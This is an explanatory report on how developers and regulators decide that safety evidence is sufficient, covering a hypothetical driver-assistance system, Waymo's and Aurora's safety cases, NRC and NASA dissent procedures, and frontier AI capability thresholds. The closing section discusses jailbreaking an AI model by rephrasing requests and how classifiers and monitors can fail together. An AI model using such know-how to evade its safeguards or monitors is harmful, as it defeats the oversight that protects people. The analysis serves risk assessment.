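Rae and Alexander would prefer experts to describe risks and explain their uncertainty instead of presenting their estimates as measurements. They want analysts to state what they are asking the experts to do and why they expect those experts to do it well. The calculation of test hours still needs a number, but a reviewer can examine that number only if the safety case also contains the thinking behind it. For the estimate in the example, a usable record might be:

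| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can a driver one second behind not avoid a collision when the car brakes hard at 110 km/h on a dry motorway? |
| Experts and answers | The three names, their relevant experience, both rounds of estimates and the weighted result of 0.17 |
| Reasons | Drivers in the track trials expected the braking; many following cars have automatic emergency braking |
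| Alternatives considered | The lower figure from the track trials, rejected because those drivers were unusually alert |
| What would change it | Five or more collisions in the first ten false brakings with a car that close behind, or a simulator trial with unprepared drivers that gives a figure above 0.25 |

The last entry may allow facts to correct the judgement. If the true probability were 0.17, there would be less than a 2 per cent chance of five or more collisions in ten cases. If a fleet braked falsely at the permitted rate, and another car was close behind one time in ten, it would take about a year to produce ten such cases. The simulator trial could produce an answer before release, which is a good reason to run it first.

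Records like this also make later elicitations easier. Once the manufacturer has an answer from the fleet data or the simulator trial, it can compare that answer with each expert's range. After a few dozen such comparisons, it will know which experts' 90 per cent ranges to trust. It can also test new experts on the same questions, provided they have not seen the results.

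## How the release decision is made and reviewed

After the highway system's engineers finish their tests, reviews and estimates, the company decides whether customers may use the system. At the companies that have described their process, senior managers make or oversee this decision, relying heavily on summaries of other people's work. The engineers know the evidence best, but they also have reasons to want the project finished.

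Under Clause 12 of ISO 21448, developers evaluate whether they have achieved SOTIF as a whole, and ISO calls the result a "recommendation for SOTIF release". The preliminary specification used the heading "Criteria for SOTIF release" (ISO, 2019). The newer wording suits companies where one group evaluates the evidence and another has the authority to release the car.

A useful recommendation often contains more than a yes or no. Suppose the test team has driven its planned 300,000 hours without a false braking. The plan assumed that 10 per cent of drivers close behind could not avoid a collision, but the experts have since raised that figure to 17 per cent, which increases the target to about 510,000 hours. The hours already driven now support the criterion at 83 per cent confidence instead of 95. The manufacturer could refuse the release and keep its hundred test cars driving for another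 seven months.

It could also restrict the system to light traffic. The original 300,000 hours would then be enough if another car is close behind in only 5 per cent of false brakings instead of 10, and if the system brakes falsely no more often in light traffic than it did in the tests. Whoever signs the release would need to know about that second condition.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should determine that a vehicle is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, does it. Its reviewers apply twelve criteria to each candidate release:

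| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against each |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car copes with conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
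| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in tests and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
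| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible consequence of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve each risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new risks in service and trigger a suspension |

False braking would count mainly under the impeded progress criterion. Waymo compares the rate of improper stops and slowing with a target, pays special attention to places near fast roads, and estimates how much these events add to the collision rate. The high-severity assessment uses the rate at which new dangerous scenarios appear, much like the novelty estimate described earlier for unknown hazards. Other criteria, such as risk management, concern how thoroughly people have done the work rather than how the car drives.

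Each evaluation method has an owner, a technical specialist who recommends targets and writes a report on every candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides and is accountable for the result. The board also approves the targets. The company sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to adjust a target to fit a disappointing result.

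The board can attach conditions to an approval. It can exclude some weather or roads, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more of that mileage in one city than another. A mileage cap or a small pilot fleet limits total harm while the manufacturer learns more, but it does not reduce the danger to a motorist following one of the cars. Excluding the weather or roads that cause false braking would reduce that danger as well as total harm.

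### Weighing a weak result against strong ones

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that companies cannot currently add up risks from such different sources into a single figure, so the decision-makers weigh the results qualitatively. No criterion formally outranks the others, and missing one target seldom makes a risk unreasonable by itself, although single events have blocked releases and restricted active services. Newer criteria may carry less weight, because Waymo often uses them only for information until staff from several departments agree to make them part of the formal review.

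This flexibility is reasonable where two methods measure much the same thing. If a simulation predicts slightly too many collisions but extensive driving with nearly the same software shows very few, the reviewers may have good grounds to trust the driving. The flexibility is much harder to justify where the methods concern different hazards. A car that is excellent at avoiding crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes can still stop for a shadow on an open motorway, and its skill at avoiding those crashes does not reduce the risk to people in the car behind.

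Good results can also offset bad ones within a single criterion. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares the car with the reference driver in individual scenarios but grades them in groups, each with a minimum score. A group can therefore meet its minimum despite a bad result in one scenario, and that result can go unnoticed unless it also shows up under another criterion. The highway manufacturer could avoid the worst of this problem by listing in advance the targets that no other result may offset, such as the rate of hard false braking.

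Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria are. For example, a frequency threshold in the high-severity assessment appears only as ">X%". They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, then on minimum benchmarks. That order is sensible for writing a standard, but it does not explain why a company already carrying passengers could not publish its current targets. Favarò and colleagues also warn other companies that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without supporting processes that the paper leaves out.

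### How Waymo checks its own safety case

In each release review, Waymo decides whether to release one version of its software. In a separate safety case, a team of safety experts explains and challenges the methods used in every review. The team's members did not design or carry out those methods. The people responsible for the methods then check that the team has described them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

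The company tests the result through what it calls a case credibility assessment. Assessors work from the top down, asking whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the overall claim. They also work from the bottom up, asking how much they can trust each item of evidence and whether its coverage is sufficient. They check that staff work as the documents describe. For each argument, the writers record its limitations and the alternatives they rejected, to guard against confirmation bias.

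*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) provides tables for scoring a safety case from the bottom up. Assessors score each claim on procedural support (whether the company has specified a suitable process) and on implementation support (whether it can show that people applied the process). They score the state of the evidence separately.

For the highway system, a written rule for choosing test routes would be procedural support, and driving logs that match the rule would be implementation support. The claim that the routes represent customers' driving could score well on both and still be false, because the rule might omit low sun. Someone has to question the rule itself, because the scoring table can't show whether it is adequate. Schnelle and colleagues call their method a starting point that is "not conclusive on its own" and intend the scores mainly for decisions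 about internal improvements.

### Independent review

Reviewers vary in how independent they are of the developer. A reviewer may be a colleague on the same team, someone in a department with a different manager, or an employee of another company. More independent reviewers face less pressure to approve a colleague's work or keep a launch on schedule, but outsiders know less about the system, usually depend on the developer for access, and are often paid by the developer.

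The order in which reviewers read the material also affects their independence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns a safety case for an AI model, suggests that reviewers form their own view of the residual risk and the case's weakest parts before reading the developer's view. A reviewer who starts with the highway team's statement that unmapped signs are the only remaining doubt may not think to look for others.

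Outside reviews also differ in what they cover. Waymo (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies. The auditors concluded that the programme follows an industry guide to assessing safety cases and satisfies the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has an orderly process and uses it, but it is not an independent assessment of whether the cars are safe.

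### The review of Aurora's safety case

Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, internally assesses the evidence for each claim in its safety case and reports every quarter to a Safety Review Board on assumptions, limitations and open findings. In the first quarter of 2026, while it was expanding its driverless network, the company hired the engineering firm Edge Case to examine the safety case.

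The review took three months. According to Edge Case, its reviewers examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims they chose themselves. They compared the case with American federal safety elements and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. They found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained", and said that hard facts support Aurora's claims.

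A review of the whole structure can reveal a missing topic or a claim with no support. The value of checking a sample of claims depends on the sample's size, which the announcement does not give. Suppose a safety case has 500 claims, 27 of them without adequate evidence. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a one in 20 chance of missing all 27. Reviewers can do better by choosing the claims where a mistake would be most dangerous, but only if they already know which those are.

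The announcement also says the result emphasises the system's "maturity and readiness for America's highways". The three findings do not establish that, since a well-organised and regularly updated case can still have too loose a criterion. The announcement lists no gaps and does not include the report, so readers cannot judge how serious any problems were. Aurora's lorries were already driving without anyone on board, so the review was not a condition of their first release.

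Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The announcement discloses this and says he does not select projects, review reports or influence them. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* repeats that assurance. An earlier release on Business Wire described Aurora's chief executive as its Accountable Executive for safety management, so the person accountable for safety at Aurora also helps to govern the firm that reviewed its safety case. A sceptical reader would want to see the report before giving its findings much weight, although his board seat does not show that they are wrong.

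Systematic methods for evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). The paper proposes tracing a developer's argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, then evaluating the quality of the evidence. This comparison should help reviewers notice omissions, unless the earlier cases omitted the same things.

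### California's fixed gate and open judgement

A regulator can review a safety case without being the developer's client or supplier. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took on this role in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, manufacturers must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas to obtain a permit. The department evaluates the substance of the safety case and may hire outside technical experts. By contrast, federal safety self-assessments are voluntary, and the federal agency does not approve them.

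The department has wide discretion. It must approve an application to test if the application is "sufficient" and meets all the requirements, but it decides what is sufficient. It can permit commercial deployment only after the manufacturer's testing has satisfied it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

A mileage requirement that anyone can check accompanies this open judgement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out two phases of testing, first with a safety driver and then without one. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy ones 500,000. Britain's draft principles contain no such figure, and the new UN rules for driverless systems also put less weight on pass/fail criteria.

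The 100,000-mile requirement is far too low to demonstrate safety. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have a 69 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The highway system would cover the distance in about 1,600 hours at 100 km/h, compared with a target of 300,000 hours. Even a version that braked falsely once in 1,000 hours, a hundred times the limit, would have a one in five chance of covering it without braking falsely.

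The requirement is still useful as a minimum because it stops the department from approving a car with almost no road experience on the basis of persuasive documents alone. Since a safety case is also required, a manufacturer can't present its mileage as sufficient proof. Much then depends on whether the department has staff who can find flaws in a technical argument.

The department can also revisit its decision after approval. Manufacturers must report hard braking, among other events, which would give the department direct evidence about a fault like the highway system's. It can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in certain weather, and revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must get a modified permit and meet further mileage and safety case requirements for seven kinds of change, including a change to the level of automation. The rules may not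 last, since the California Teamsters, a union, have promised legal action and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### How a flawed case can collect every signature

The highway system's original argument for its obstacle detector multiplied two error rates that rise together beneath overhead signs, which hid a false-braking rate of once in 15,000 hours. It could have passed every kind of review described here:

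| Reviewer | What the reviewer correctly confirms | How the flaw survives |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the radar tests | The team ran all 500 tests properly | Few of the tests took place beneath signs |
| Steering committee | The calculated rate meets the target | The summary omits the assumption behind the calculation |
| Process auditor | Staff followed company policy | The policy does not require anyone to test the assumption |
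| Outside firm | The structure is complete and the sampled claims have evidence | The sample does not include this claim |
| Regulator | The case covers every required area and the cars have driven far enough | A car this bad has a 90 per cent chance of no false braking in 1,600 hours |

Each of the five reviewers who signed relied on someone else to have examined the multiplication, so their signatures were not five independent checks. The manufacturer could guard against this by asking everyone who signs to record which steps of the argument they checked themselves and which they took on trust. Before the final decision, someone would compare the records and send any step that nobody had checked back for review.

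## How disagreement about sufficiency is handled

Whoever checks the multiplication in the obstacle detector's safety argument may disagree with the author about whether it is sound. A company needs to know in advance how it will settle such disagreements, and the right method depends on what they are about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two engineers who both think the highway system needs more testing may have different reasons:

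| Subject of the dispute | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Should the system match average drivers or careful ones? | A choice by someone with the authority to make it |
| The facts | How often is another car close behind? | Measurement |
| The step from evidence to claim | Do test results from Spain apply in Belgium? | A comparison test, once the two sides agree how close the match must be |
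| What the team may have missed | Is there a cause of false braking that nobody has listed? | A discovery can prove that there is, but nothing can prove that there isn't, so someone must decide when to stop looking |

Data can help people choose a criterion by showing how many injuries each option would allow. But people who agree on every figure can still disagree about how much risk to impose on motorists who never chose the system. It helps to ask each side what result would change their minds. If both name the same measurement, the company should take that measurement. If neither can name one, more testing will only delay the decision.

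Real disputes often mix several kinds of disagreement. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, decided that applicants may reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes the objections among nearly 140 comments. Some opponents pointed to the departments' different risk thresholds, which is a dispute about the criterion. Others feared that classification would prevent independent civilian reviewers from checking the facts. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements. This answers the objection about thresholds, but reviewers will still have to decide for each application whether results from a military reactor apply to a commercial one.

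### A dispute about simulated hours

Suppose the highway system's test cars have driven 200,000 hours without a false braking event, and a simulator has added another 100,000. The safety case counts both towards the 300,000-hour target. A simulation specialist on the review team accepts this, but a camera specialist does not. Without the simulated hours, the evidence supports the limit at 86 per cent confidence instead of 95.

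The reviewers first identify what they agree on. Both accept the limit of one false braking in 100,000 hours, the road results and the simulator's model of traffic. The camera specialist also accepts the simulated camera in most conditions, because the team has compared it with recorded drives. They disagree only about whether the simulated camera reports false obstacles about as often as the real one when the sun is low behind an overhead sign. If it does not, the simulator could run for a million hours without reproducing a main cause of false braking.

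They then write the doubt down as a defeater, with the name of the person who raised it, the software version, the hours it affects and the result that would close it. To test it, they choose 1,000 passes beneath signs on a track, with low sun behind the signs, and the team then recreates each pass in the simulator. They count false obstacle reports because these are much more common than false brakings. If the real camera makes 30 and the simulated one makes fewer than 15, the simulated hours will not count. Chance could easily explain a smaller gap, but rarely one that large. Both reviewers sign this rule before the first pass so that neither can reinterpret the result afterwards.

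The track test will take until autumn, when the sun is low at convenient hours, but the manufacturer wants to launch in June. It could release the system but stop it from operating when the sun is low ahead. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, so it does not have to rely on the disputed camera. If 5 per cent of the driving was in low sun, the team still has 190,000 road hours and 95,000 simulated hours in the permitted conditions. It needs another 15,000 simulated hours, which a computer can run in days.

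If the camera specialist doubted the simulator in every condition, the manufacturer would have to rely on the road hours alone, which support a limit of about one false braking in 67,000 hours. That would be enough if the system operated only in traffic light enough that another car was close behind in at most one in 15 false brakings, instead of one in ten. If the doubt concerned conditions that nobody has thought of, no track test could settle it, and somebody with authority would have to decide how many of the 300,000 hours must be real rather than simulated.

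### Ways to close a dispute

The two reviewers found a test they both accepted, but many disputes end in other ways:

| Method | What would happen in the simulation dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The reviewers talk until they agree | The more senior or more patient person may simply outlast the other |
| Majority | The review team votes | Four people who know little about cameras can outvote the one who does |
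| Safety veto | The safety manager can refuse the release alone | One overcautious person can block a system that would prevent injuries |
| Escalation | A senior manager decides | The manager knows less about the evidence and feels more pressure from the schedule |
| Conditional release | The system goes on sale without low-sun operation | The company may lift the restriction before anyone has done the test |
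| Recorded dissent | The company releases the system and files the objection | The objection has no effect unless somebody acts on it |

Voting is a poor way to settle a question of fact, because the number of people who believe the simulated camera is realistic has no effect on whether it is. Voting is easier to defend as a way to choose a criterion, although the voters should then include people who represent the motorists at risk. Consensus is worth trying first, since people who have to explain their reasons may find they disagree about less than they thought.

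The strength of a veto depends on the independence of the person who holds it. At NASA, senior specialists in engineering, safety and health serve as technical authorities. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, archived in 2008, their authority comes from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and their funding does not depend on the projects they oversee. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* adds that their directions on their own requirements bind programme managers. A manager who disagrees can ask for a review at a higher level, so a safety specialist can stop a decision but cannot block it indefinitely without persuading someone more senior.

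Escalation, conditional release and recorded dissent also work well together. A senior manager could approve the highway system for use except when the sun is low, and record both the camera specialist's objection and the test the system must pass before the company lifts that restriction. The record would matter most if the cars later braked without cause, because investigators could see what the company knew when it decided.

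### The NRC's differing professional opinions

The NRC has separate procedures for employees who object to a draft decision and those who object to an established one. For a draft, they use the non-concurrence process. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) set out the second procedure in a directive:

1. The employee discusses the objection informally with a supervisor or the managers responsible, unless special circumstances prevent it.
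2. The employee submits a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it and possible alternatives. The employee also rates its urgency, safety significance and complexity. A manager can submit the form for someone who wants confidentiality.
3. A programme manager screens the submission within ten business days and may spend another ten trying to arrange an agreement.
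4. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three experts. The employee can nominate candidates, and one of them normally joins the panel. As far as possible, nobody on it should have helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates them and reports, all within 75 business days of being set up. It should disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
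6. A senior official, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's conclusions do not bind this official.
7. The employee can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director, or to the Commission itself for offices that report to it. That decision is final. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

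The time limits are goals that allow 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total. Under the directive, managers act "as appropriate" in the meantime if the objection seems to concern an immediate danger, so they judge whether to suspend the disputed decision. After the final decision, employees must carry out the resulting tasks even if they still disagree.

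The panel is the best part of this procedure because experts who did not create the problem hear the objection. The sixth step weakens it, since the official who decides usually runs the office whose work is in dispute. In one case, an employee objected to how NRC staff were closing a long-running safety issue. Leeds (2008), in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, appointed the panel as director of the office that regulates reactors. Documents released by NRC (2010) show that Leeds also wrote the statement of views for the appeal in July 2009, eight months after appointing the panel. An official in that position may be fair, but the employee has reason to wonder whether that is so.

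The NRC changed its Differing Views Program in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case will work only on that case, and a screening tool will match the effort to the issue's safety significance. Mike King, the executive director, said many past objections were not very significant for safety and that the agency did not want to spend years on them. Congress had asked for this in the ADVANCE Act, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also urged the agency to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

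Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, so the procedures were probably not a major cause of slow licensing, though they could seriously delay an individual decision. Faster answers would help dissenters as well as applicants. The screening is more worrying. Employees often object because they think colleagues have underestimated a danger, and if that disputed estimate determines the screening result, the objection will get little attention. There is also little evidence for the new timetable. Two pilot cases averaged 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences.

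### NASA's formal dissent

NASA protected dissenting opinions after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA (2013) traces the protection to the findings of the board that investigated the accident. The agency has called the procedure "formal dissent" since 2020. Its documents describe these steps:

1. The engineer decides whether the disagreement is serious enough. In NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an archived presentation, a dissent must have a sound rationale and be important enough for higher management to review. "The other alternative is better" does not qualify, and neither does a choice the engineer would not have made but can live with.
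2. The engineer specifically asks for the dissent to be recorded and resolved, as NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains. Objecting in a meeting is not enough.
3. After consultation, the engineer and the managers document the disagreement.
4. The technical authorities guide the dissent through successive levels of management until someone resolves it. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) confirms that it can go all the way to the Administrator.

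The threshold keeps senior managers from having to settle every difference of taste. The phrase that describes a dissenter's purpose, "for the good of NASA", is still broad. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) lists mission success, safety and the individual project among the things it covers.

NASA's procedure can be much faster than the NRC's original one because it needs only a documented disagreement and available managers, but the people who decide may be less familiar with the technical question at each level. A manufacturer could combine the two by giving a small expert panel a few days to advise the senior manager. For the simulation dispute, the panel would need a camera engineer from outside the project and someone who has checked simulators against road data.

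### Results and retaliation

Very little evidence shows how often these procedures change a decision. NASA refers to "numerous examples" of dissents that led to changes, but a success rate can't be calculated from examples alone. An agency would have to publish how many people dissented, how many decisions changed, and preferably how many of the rejected objections later proved correct.

Researchers know more about how employees perceive the risk of speaking up. An internal study of reprisal at the NRC, released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), brought together several surveys. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. In the 2015 survey, about 62 per cent were willing to use the formal procedures and about 15 per cent were unwilling,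 most of whom feared negative consequences. A fifth of all employees had heard of someone who faced a negative reaction in the previous year after raising a differing view.

People who had objected reported worse experiences. Government Executive (2014) reported that 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32 per cent thought anyone had fully considered their views before the decision. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several employees received lower performance ratings in the period immediately after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the objections caused the lower ratings. A comparison with similar employees who had not objected would have been more informative.

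The NRC's study found that the data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal. Lochbaum (2018) disagreed in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, and obtained results that the NRC had blacked out. Everyone who answered the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences, though Lochbaum acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent.

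His argument from the NRC's own definitions is better. The study defines a chilling effect as a perception that managers suppress or discourage concerns, or that raising one will lead to reprisal. The surveys show that some employees have that perception, whether or not reprisals are common. The agency found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, but that is weak evidence that reprisals are rare, because people who fear retaliation for an objection may also fear reporting the retaliation.

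A ban on retaliation is therefore only a start for the highway manufacturer. The company could also have someone outside the project compare the ratings, pay and assignments of people who object with those of similar colleagues over the next few years. There would be few cases to compare, but several lower ratings in a row would be a reason to investigate.

### Who has to prove what

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets doubted that the rubber seals would work in the cold. They had reasons to think cold made the seals less effective, but no shuttle had flown in such low temperatures. In effect, they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they could not, because the same lack of data that made the launch risky kept them from proving that it would fail. The launch went ahead, a seal failed, and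 all seven astronauts died.

If the managers had instead required proof that the seals would work at that temperature, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

The NRC's procedure for established positions would not have helped that night, because even its new timetable allows at least 11 business days. Under NASA's later procedure, the doubt could in principle have reached the Administrator within hours, but somebody would still have had to invoke the procedure formally, at short notice and against managers' wishes. More importantly, a right to be heard at a higher level does not determine who has to prove what. An Administrator who also asked for proof that the seals would fail would have reached the same decision.

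The burden of proof can also shift during a dispute. One of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona exploded during a test. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, explains that the licence allowed the reactor to run for up to ten days with one generator unavailable. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, so at first it had to justify running longer. The NRC approved the requests, and staff who disagreed filed differing professional opinions. These objectors then had to show that an established decision was wrong.

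The wait for an answer also favoured the decision, because under the 2023 goal of 135 business days, a 62-day permission could easily expire long before the answer arrived. The 2026 goal would allow an answer while the permission was still in force, which is the best argument for the faster procedure. In the highway example, the camera specialist should raise the doubt before anyone approves the release, while the team that wrote the safety case still has to justify counting the simulated hours.

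### Default rules

A company also needs a rule for disputes that remain open when the decision is due. One possible rule is "no release until all doubts are closed". It protects motorists who did not agree to take part in an experiment, and it gives the developer a reason to answer objections properly. But it also lets a single reviewer delay a good system indefinitely by raising one doubt after another. In the earlier example, human drivers had 100 injury collisions a year over the distance the fleet covers. If the highway system would have 48, including eight from false braking, each year of delay allows 52 injury collisions that the system could have prevented.

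The opposite rule, "release unless someone shows it is unsafe", avoids that drawback and keeps vague objections from blocking a release. But it rewards weak testing. A car that brakes falsely ten times as often as the limit allows will probably pass a 1,000-hour test but almost certainly fail one of 300,000 hours, so a manufacturer can sell it by running only the short test.

POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that a presidential order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and limits the fees it can recover if it is late. A deadline stops reviewers from delaying indefinitely, but it does not settle whether they should approve or refuse when a doubt is still open. If an agency has too few experienced reviewers to examine the evidence in time, pressure to approve can shift the burden onto objectors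 without any change in the rules. The NRC has this shortage now; one of its commissioners told Congress in May that it had lost its most experienced people.

A more workable rule divides the burden of proof between the developer and the reviewer. The developer first has to show that the system meets a criterion set in advance. A reviewer who still objects must then identify the claim in doubt, give a plausible reason why it might be false and, where possible, propose a test. The developer has to answer every objection that meets this standard. If the answer is not ready by the deadline, the system can go on sale only with a restriction that removes the disputed risk. If no such restriction exists and the possible harm is serious, the developer must delay the release.

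In the simulation dispute, this rule would let customers use the highway system in June, but not in low sun. The manufacturer would have a commercial reason to complete the track test, because removing that restriction would make the car more attractive. The camera specialist could not extend the restriction just by raising new, vaguer doubts after the simulator had passed.

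## How AI developers judge sufficiency without settled standards

Dividing the burden of proof between developer and reviewer works only if someone has set a criterion in advance. ISO 21448 at least requires carmakers to write one. Developers of frontier AI models, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, have no settled standard to follow. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write their own safety policies, test their models against them, and decide when the evidence is good enough to release a model.

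*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still call the debate about such safety cases "nascent". The decisions that companies have described so far depend mainly on a list of dangerous capabilities with a threshold for each, which is simpler than a safety case.

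### From a dangerous capability to a release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections are insufficient, and call for tests that bring out everything a model can do. In outline, a developer takes these steps:

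1. Name a capability that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. Set a threshold that describes how much of the capability would be dangerous.
3. Test the model with good tools and expert help.
4. Judge whether the results put the model below the threshold, put it above, or leave the question open.
5. Judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
6. Decide whether to continue training, use the model internally or release it, and with what restrictions.

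OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards that do this during development as well. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) adds that the rules call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

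These thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much harm is acceptable. The acceptance criterion, in the sense of ISO 21448, is the phrase "sufficiently minimized", which sets no rate of harm. The highway manufacturer would be in a similar position if its rules defined exactly how hard braking must be to count as dangerous, but required only that false braking be sufficiently rare.

### What "cannot rule out" means

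A capability test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A model that fails to break into a well-protected browser may be unable to do so, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or an unhelpful prompt.

Chance also makes it harder to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Suppose a model fails in 20 independent attempts to exploit one kind of flaw. At 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can therefore lack proof that a model is above a threshold without having nearly enough evidence to show that it is below.

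By 7 August 2026, before it had finished testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to evaluations over the previous few days and to expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to apply the controls, without requiring proof that Astra was dangerous.

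By 1 September the company had stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and, on a hardened operating system, turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

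These demonstrations are better evidence than a benchmark score because they show the model doing what the threshold describes. But the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI describes attacks on only a few, so someone had to judge that success against those few was enough. That judgement was cautious, because the Critical label brings stricter safeguards.

OpenAI gave the same label to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems during tests by the security firm Irregular. It also reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have used those 15 challenges to argue that its model did not qualify.

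### Judging the safeguards

OpenAI also had to decide whether its protections were good enough for a Critical model. It concluded that they were, and published some of its results. In tests of whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with classifiers, which are programs that look for misuse, and with monitors that can stop a task if the model's reasoning or actions appear unauthorised.

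The improvement is large, but the refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker. An attacker, unlike a driving hazard such as low sun, can search for weaknesses by rephrasing a request until it works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

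Much therefore depends on the classifiers. If they stop 99 per cent of the requests that the model lets through, fewer than one in 1,000 requests gets past both. But if a disguise that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers half the time, about one in 24 gets past both, which is 50 times as many. The highway system's camera and radar also failed together, beneath overhead signs. A safety case for Astra would need evidence about how often its layers fail together.

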